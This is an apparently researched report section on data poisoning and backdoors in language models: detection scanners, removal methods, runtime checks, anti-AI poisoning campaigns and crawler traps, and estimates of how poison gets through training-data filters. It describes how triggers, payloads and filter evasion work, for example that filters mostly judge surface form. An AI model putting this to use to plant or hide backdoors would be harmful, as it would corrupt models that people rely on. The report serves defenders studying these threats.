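Trying every trigger on the finished model isn't feasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token strings. For some other kinds of model, researchers start from a guess at the trigger and improve it step by step. On language models, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), this search oscillates severely and doesn't reliably recover the trigger.

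A scanner called BAIT looks for the payload instead. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, reports that BAIT won both of the programme's language-model rounds. If an attacker has trained a model to write a fixed sentence, each word of the sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a payload. It adds the token to a set of clean prompts and checks whether the model goes on to write the same sequence with high probability whatever the prompt.

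BAIT should work better against a backdoor that always produces the same apology than against one that produces random gibberish, which has no fixed sequence to find. However, a clean chatbot also completes "I'm sorry, but I" predictably.

Microsoft researchers developed a scanner that looks for the trigger. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain, it works in three stages:

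1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it write. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce examples from their poisoned training data.
2. Look for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts and measure how the model reacts. With a real trigger, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt, its output changes greatly, and the range of likely outputs narrows.

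*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had up to 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%.

The third stage would partly work against a defender who is looking for gibberish. It measures the range of likely outputs by entropy,

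$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\,\ln p(w),$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $w$. When a trigger leads to a fixed sentence, $H$ falls almost to zero. When it leads to random tokens, $H$ should rise, up to 10.8 if the model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens. A scanner could be adapted to look for a rise as well, and the other two signals might still work.

The first stage may be a bigger problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker planted the backdoor through fine-tuning, where poison can make up a large part of the data. The 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's pretraining data. If that model reproduced poison only as often as it occurred in training, a scan of 510 outputs would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any. More generally, *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* finds that even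 when detectors are highly accurate on standard benchmarks, their performance depends heavily on how the backdoor was planted.

Defenders sometimes don't need the exact trigger. In tests of a very small model, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds text related to the trigger. For a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but a person could probably guess the trigger from them. A trigger that is a meaningless string may have no related phrases to find.

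A developer looking for gibberish has the advantage of knowing what the payload looks like. They could take rare strings from the training data, add each to the same prompt and check whether the next few tokens are noise. Generating 20 tokens for each of ten million strings would produce 200 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the number that the 13-billion-parameter model trained on. Nobody seems to have published such a search.

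It would also require access to the training data, which companies that use someone else's model rarely have. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it to check a model they reach only through an online service. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### Training the backdoor away

A developer who finds the trigger can train the model to answer normally when it appears. This would probably work well, since a hundred examples of the opposite behaviour greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

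If a developer doesn't know the trigger, the simplest option is to keep training on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that the language-switching backdoor faded roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before. They report no such test for the gibberish backdoor. The best evidence on that comes from the 2024 study, in which it survived clean post-training, and this suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on ordinary training to remove it.

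More aggressive training can make backdoors harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, had this effect. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cites a more specialised form, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training. It improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

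Another approach is to plant a second backdoor on purpose. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, began by measuring how triggers change a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For a trigger $t$, they calculated the average change at each layer $\ell$,

$$\Delta_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\big),$$

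where $D$ is a set of prompts and $h_\ell$ gives the activations. They then compared different triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction. When two triggers of the same type both made a model comply with harmful requests, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. It was still 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types, such as an inserted word and a Shakespearean style.

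Removing one backdoor may weaken another. Researchers used 200 examples to plant a backdoor with a trigger they had chosen, then trained the model on 200 more to refuse harmful requests containing that trigger. They report that this substantially reduced the success of an unknown backdoor in the same model, kept the model useful, and worked better than existing methods.

Iwahana and colleagues assume the defender knows what the unknown backdoor is meant to do. This assumption is less limiting for denial of service, because a model can be made useless in only a few ways, and a developer could plant and remove a dummy backdoor for each. But the main tests used jailbreak backdoors planted through fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that a gibberish backdoor planted during pretraining would respond the same way.

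Developers might also be able to disable the backdoor inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when triggered. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control what the model did next. Removing certain other features could suppress the switch. However, the researchers already knew the trigger, and a developer who knows it can also retrain the model or block the string.

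### Catching it in use

The operator's software can detect gibberish after a few dozen tokens by measuring the text's perplexity as the model writes. It can then stop the answer and try again. If the system retrieves web pages, the software can leave out half of them and see whether the gibberish persists. With 16 pages, halving the remaining pages each time identifies the one that contains the trigger in four tries. About ten more tries would narrow a 4,000-token page down to a few tokens, provided that no cut splits the trigger.

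The operator could then block that string everywhere and report it to the model's developer. So the first few failures may be enough to expose the backdoor, if somebody investigates them.

If a publisher attacks a model to keep it from using the publisher's pages, the attack succeeds when the system drops those pages. The user may still get an answer from other sources.

If the trigger is part of the user's question, such as a politician's name, the operator can't remove it without changing the question. Switching to another model would help, unless that model's developer trained on the same poisoned web pages.

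Endless text needs a different check, because repetition is predictable and so has low perplexity. A 2,000-token limit would shorten a 16,384-token answer by about 88%. But a limit can also cut off a real answer. In the BadThink attack on reasoning models, the padding came before the genuine reasoning, so a strict limit could leave the user with no answer instead of a long one.

Denial-of-service backdoors are harder to detect in agents that run unattended. An agent that works overnight may fail hundreds of times before anyone reads its output. *SilentCall* (2026) describes software guardrails that inspect an agent's tool calls without needing the model's parameters or training data. The backdoor in that paper sends passwords or other credentials to an attacker, which a guardrail can detect in a single call. To catch the shopping agent that keeps clicking a broken button, a guardrail would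 have to detect over many calls that the task isn't progressing.

Plausible refusals may go unnoticed for longer. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) proposes comparing the meaning of a model's answers with a normal baseline and checking its answers to fixed test questions. This method reached 92.5% accuracy with no false positives on one backdoored model, but the paper leaves tests on other models and larger sets of responses to future work. The method might detect an unusual refusal, but the fixed questions would miss a refusal limited to one subject unless one of them mentioned that subject. An operator could also use a second model to check whether each refused request was harmless.

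When many products use the same poisoned model, each company may see only a few odd failures and not realise that others have the same problem. If the model's files are public, the developer can't force everyone who downloaded them to install a repaired version.

### Does poisoning favour the defender?

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Anthropic used this argument to justify publishing the 250-document result, which it expected to help defenders more than attackers. It argued that knowing how many documents are needed helps attackers little, because their main difficulty was already getting documents into the training data. Attackers must also design poison that survives post-training and targeted defences.

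Acting after the attacker helps a defender only if the defender can recognise the poison. The filtering model in the Phantom Transfer experiments had a full description of the attack and still missed nearly all of the poison. Zhang and colleagues think a dedicated attacker could probably get around a fixed list of filters. The 250-document result also means that the search gets harder as the training data grows, because the number of poisoned documents to find stays the same. A developer who finds them only after training has already paid to train the model.

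The defender seems to benefit from moving second when the payload is gibberish. The attacker must first commit to text that a filter can recognise, and the gibberish is obvious as soon as it appears. The advantage is much smaller when the payload is a plausible refusal, which can pass through filters and go unnoticed in use.

The case for publishing is stronger than the general claim about who has the advantage, because it only requires the result to help defenders more than attackers. Before October 2025, a developer could reasonably have assumed that poisoning a larger model would take proportionally more documents.

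## Who is trying to make language models worse, and has it worked?

Website owners, opponents of AI, commercial rivals and states could all gain if language models worked badly. The best evidence of deliberate attempts concerns opponents of AI. Some feed faulty text to crawlers (programs that collect web pages), and others post false stories for models to pick up. A little of this text has reached a public training dataset, but that doesn't show that it has damaged a model.

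### Who would gain

Website owners have the most practical grievance. A search engine copies a site's pages but sends visitors in return, and AI companies send far fewer. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) quotes mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic. Google's search crawler read about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent back, while OpenAI's crawler read 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.

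Crawlers can also slow a site down. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes an institute that publishes water-quality data for New York State. The institute's site received more than 150,000 page requests in 20 days, an estimated 80 to 95% of them from AI bots. The institute wanted to block the bots so that human visitors could use the site, and had no particular wish to harm a model.

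Most other site owners also seem to choose blocking. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. The hypothetical publisher in the 2024 pretraining study would go further and use a trigger to make models write gibberish about its pages. But it would first have to poison the model's training data, while blocking requires only a change of settings and keeps out at least the well-behaved crawlers.

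A company might want to spoil a competitor's model, much as Kaspersky allegedly tried to make rival antivirus programs malfunction. But the commercial manipulation that journalists describe requires the model to keep working, because the brands paying for it want people to believe the answers. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a growing industry that tries to influence what AI tools tell people. It also describes research suggesting that a short text in a single comment can be enough.

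The evidence that governments are trying to make language models worse is weaker still. A government might want another country's models to fail in a crisis. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that troll farms show false content to millions of people every month and that models may learn from it. But troll farms write for human readers, so their output doesn't show that any government has tried to make a model less useful.

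The remaining group opposes AI itself, some because they fear for their jobs or object to companies training on their work without permission, and others because they think the technology threatens humanity. An article from The Conversation, reposted by SoylentNews, compares data poisoning to sabotage in labour disputes and discusses whether it could count as civil disobedience. According to the article, the legal position of individuals who poison data is unclear, and US or UK computer-misuse laws might apply.

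Few opponents of AI seem to attempt data poisoning. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities that discuss AI and found 3,312 that proposed or discussed a concrete action or tool against it. Only 151 of those posts (4.6%) concerned data poisoning, and 64 concerned traps for crawlers. The 25 communities don't include r/poisonai, which has about 45,000 subscribers, so these counts leave out one of the campaigns that attracted the most attention.

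### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a web service that drew press coverage in January 2026, produces faulty text and code for AI crawlers to collect. A statement on its website, quoted in Landymore's *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026), calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and continues, "In response to this threat we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Landymore repeats this claim without independently confirming it.

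To take part, a site owner sets their web server to forward requests from any AI crawler it recognises to Poison Fountain. The server then returns the poisoned content to the crawler as if it were one of the site's own pages. Poison Fountain generates new content for every request. Its developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and each took effect on every participating site without any work by the owners.

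Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service and checked 322 of them by hand. They found at least one defect, such as an invented fact, a misused programming interface or broken logic, in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the prose samples. One program saved an empty value whenever there was real data to save. One news item reported on a baseball game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist.

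The project seems to depend heavily on one person. The developer wrote 53.6% of the posts with a known author in its Reddit forum. Of the forum's 306 threads, 39.5% contained a claim that the poison works, and 16.3% contained doubts.

Poison Fountain's goal is to make models useless, but its method is closer to an integrity attack, because a programmer may well use plausible code that contains a hidden mistake. The attack would reduce availability only if the mistakes became so common that people stopped using the model.

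The poison also has no trigger, so the faulty code has to compete with all the correct code in the training data, and the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor doesn't apply to it. The article that SoylentNews reposted overlooks this when it says 250 poisoned documents could compromise the outputs of models of any size.

### Traps for crawlers

A crawler trap, or tarpit, is part of a website that generates an endless supply of linked pages. A developer released one called Nepenthes in January 2025. It writes its pages with a Markov chain, a simple program that chooses each word according to what followed the previous few words in some source text. Any short stretch looks like English, but the sentences don't make sense. The server also sends each page slowly to keep the crawler waiting.

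Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested a similar trap, Iocaine, on their own computer. They compared it with an ordinary site whose pages were the same size and had the same number of links. Their crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the trap, it still had 5,053 addresses to visit when they stopped it after 1,500 requests.

A trap like this attacks the availability of the crawler, whose operator loses time and bandwidth. Some of the text may end up in a training set as a side effect, but scattered nonsense does little to a large model's ordinary output. Operators can protect a crawler by limiting how many pages it takes from each site.

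### Nightshade

Artists had tools for poisoning image models before most of these text campaigns began. Nightshade, from researchers at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. An image generator trained on enough of these pictures learns to associate a word in their captions with the wrong thing, so it might draw something else when a user asks for a dog. According to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days of its release in January 2024, and its developers showed that fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt one prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL.

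Those figures measure interest in the tool and its effect in an experiment, not how many altered pictures people posted or whether any company's image generator got worse. Later research found that protective changes to images weaken when whoever trains the model adapts to them or simply enlarges the pictures first. Wilkowski (2026) notes in the blog post *AI poisoning* that an artist chooses one form of protection, while anyone who wants to copy the artist's style can try several ways around it. That argument applies best to Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style. With Nightshade, the developer of a large model may not know there is anything to remove.

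### From a web page to a training set

Before a language model can learn from a web page, a crawler has to fetch the page and a program has to extract the readable text. The text must then survive filtering and deduplication.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduces an analysis called HalfLife, which estimates an attacker's chance of getting through all of this. For an attacker who leaves comments on other people's websites, the chance for any one page is

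$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable}).$$

The researchers estimated the three factors as follows:

1. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies many training datasets, and detected comments on 3.4% of them.
2. They replaced real comments in the archived copies with their own question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words. The extraction program kept 71.9% of these. (The researchers posted nothing on real sites.)
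3. They ran the resulting pages through the filters for Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset. Of the pages, 28.8% passed the rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the English-language filters, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier. Together, these rates let 5.5% through.

Multiplying 0.034, 0.719 and 0.055 gives the estimate of 0.13%. This is the chance that a page the attacker visits yields a poisoned document, counting the great majority of pages that have no comments. The attacker would need to visit 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents, but would post only about 6,500 comments. The number of visits rises to more than 800,000 if the attacker uses only sites that accept comments without an account, which made up 23% of the pages with comments in a related count. Both calculations use the study's rates.

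Whether a page passed the filters seems to have depended more on the rest of the page than on the planted comment. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, not much more than the 5.5% of altered pages. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise its comments repeatedly using feedback from the filters, but survival didn't improve significantly.

Gibberish would be less likely than these comments to reach the training data, because some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before they train on it. When the researchers did this to 257 pages with denial-of-service poison, 1.2% still contained both the trigger and the garbled text, while false claims about which of two brands is better survived in 65.3% of pages. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker would need to visit about 15 million pages to get 250 gibberish documents into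 the training data, even if gibberish passed all the earlier filters as easily as fluent comments did.

Getting false claims into the data doesn't guarantee a lasting effect, either. The researchers trained models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens favoured one brand over another. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's brand in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning on clean data, the difference shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6.

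The estimates come from a simulation with one set of filters, and companies may collect and clean their data differently. Some sites also have defences against automated comments, which would lower an attacker's chances but don't show up in archived copies.

### What has reached the data

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked whether poison had reached Common Crawl by searching it for pages from eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as sources of generated text. The archive for January to June 2026 contained 564 distinct generated documents from three of the eight. Two other sites, run by Iocaine's developer, accounted for another 4,353.

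The researchers also tested how much of the text would pass the filters for FineWeb and C4, two public training datasets.

| Source | Distinct documents in Common Crawl | Kept by FineWeb's filters | Kept by C4's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain (prose) | 4 | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Nepenthes | 495 | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| A blogger's home-made trap | 55 | 69.1% | 63.6% |
| Iocaine | 4,353 | 0.0% | 3.8% |
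| Unfiltered sample of the archive | Not applicable | 8.7% | 15.3% |

The percentages for Poison Fountain and Iocaine come from text that the researchers collected or generated themselves. Poison Fountain did better than the unfiltered sample partly because only 28.1% of that sample was in English.

The filters mostly check what a page looks like. When the researchers rebuilt the blogger's trap with their own nonsense, FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of the text. After the researchers removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, the filters kept only 16.4%. The main rule that removed Poison Fountain's prose requires most words to contain a letter, and it removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation.

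Poison Fountain's code passed filters more easily than its prose. The filters for StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But StarCoder2 was trained on code repositories rather than web pages, so someone would have to upload the faulty code to a repository. A tool called Slopinator does this automatically.

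Common Crawl held only 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own address, ten of them code. The true number of poisoned documents may be higher, because sites that forward crawlers to the service show the poison under their own addresses. The text is also different every time, so nobody can find it by searching for known passages. The researchers found one independent site that used the service, but Common Crawl had no record of that site.

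Pages in the archive don't always end up in a training set, so the researchers also searched FineWeb. The release they examined goes up to June 2025, when Nepenthes was already running but Poison Fountain didn't yet exist. They scanned more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls that had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and found one of those pages. Its text mentions the Red Sox playing "against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

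One page of nonsense among 443 million documents can't noticeably affect a model, but it does show that such pages can reach training data, at about the rate the filter tests predicted. Nepenthes also put 495 distinct pages into the archive in six months. That is more than the 250 documents needed to plant a gibberish backdoor, although FineWeb's filters would keep only about 15 of the pages. More importantly, the traps weren't built to teach a model the trigger that a backdoor needs.

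### False answers from live search

The best-known success of an anti-AI campaign probably didn't involve training. Members of r/poisonai (called r/poison in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, 2026) write absurd news stories, hoping AI systems will repeat them. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, the group began in January 2026, and one of its headlines was about US regulators ruling that vanilla soy lattes are three-bean soup.

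In June, the DuckDuckGo search engine's AI search feature displayed the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on the 7th. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and fixed the result.

The citations suggest that the feature simply searched the web, found the false story and summarised it. A model with clean training data could make the same mistake. However, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor describes the episode as data poisoning (*DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026)), and the word "lobotomising" in the AdNews headline also suggests that the model itself had changed.

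How quickly a false claim appears is another clue to whether a chatbot learned it in training or found it through live search. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim less than 24 hours later. Developers don't retrain and release their models that quickly, so the chatbots almost certainly got the claim from live search, not from training data as Schneier's title suggests.

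A false answer drawn from live search disappears when the search engine drops the page or someone corrects it, but one learned in training stays until the developer retrains or replaces the model. The rabies story was also an integrity failure. It may have made DuckDuckGo's feature less trustworthy, but it didn't stop anyone from using it.

The public response to r/poisonai has been mild. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company had taken no action against the group "because it is clearly satire". That is a reasonable judgement about human readers, but a program that summarises search results may not detect the satire.

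### Has any released model become worse?

None of these accounts reports a measured loss of quality in a released language model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced the text as far as the training data but didn't train a model on it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that poisoning a commercial model is hard because companies filter and review their data, but it gives no measurements. Landymore leaves open whether companies can easily filter out poisoned data.

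In an older case, hostile users did put a chatbot out of service. Microsoft shut down Tay in 2016, after 16 hours online, because their influence had led it to post offensive messages. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* treats this as an example of poisoning, and the outcome resembles the goal of a dictionary attack. The same attack would be much harder today because users' messages to a chatbot don't usually change the model for everyone else within hours.

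The lack of a visible decline is good evidence that these campaigns haven't caused severe damage, which users would notice and developers would try to fix, but it is weak evidence against slight damage. Finding out whether Poison Fountain has made a model slightly worse at programming would require training the same model again without the poison, which only its developer could do. The campaign is also recent, and a model whose training data predates it can't have been trained on its output.

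The same accounts describe no denial-of-service backdoor outside the laboratory, but that is much weaker evidence, because ordinary users would rarely type a meaningless trigger by chance. A protest group would probably reveal a working trigger, since anyone could then type it into a chatbot and see the chatbot fail, but a criminal or a government would have good reason to keep it secret.

AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or keep, but they could learn more than outsiders by searching their own data for pages from the addresses that campaigners have announced. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend treating such announcements as warnings, because all three disclosed sources they found in the archive had appeared in Reddit posts. This would miss attackers who don't announce their addresses.
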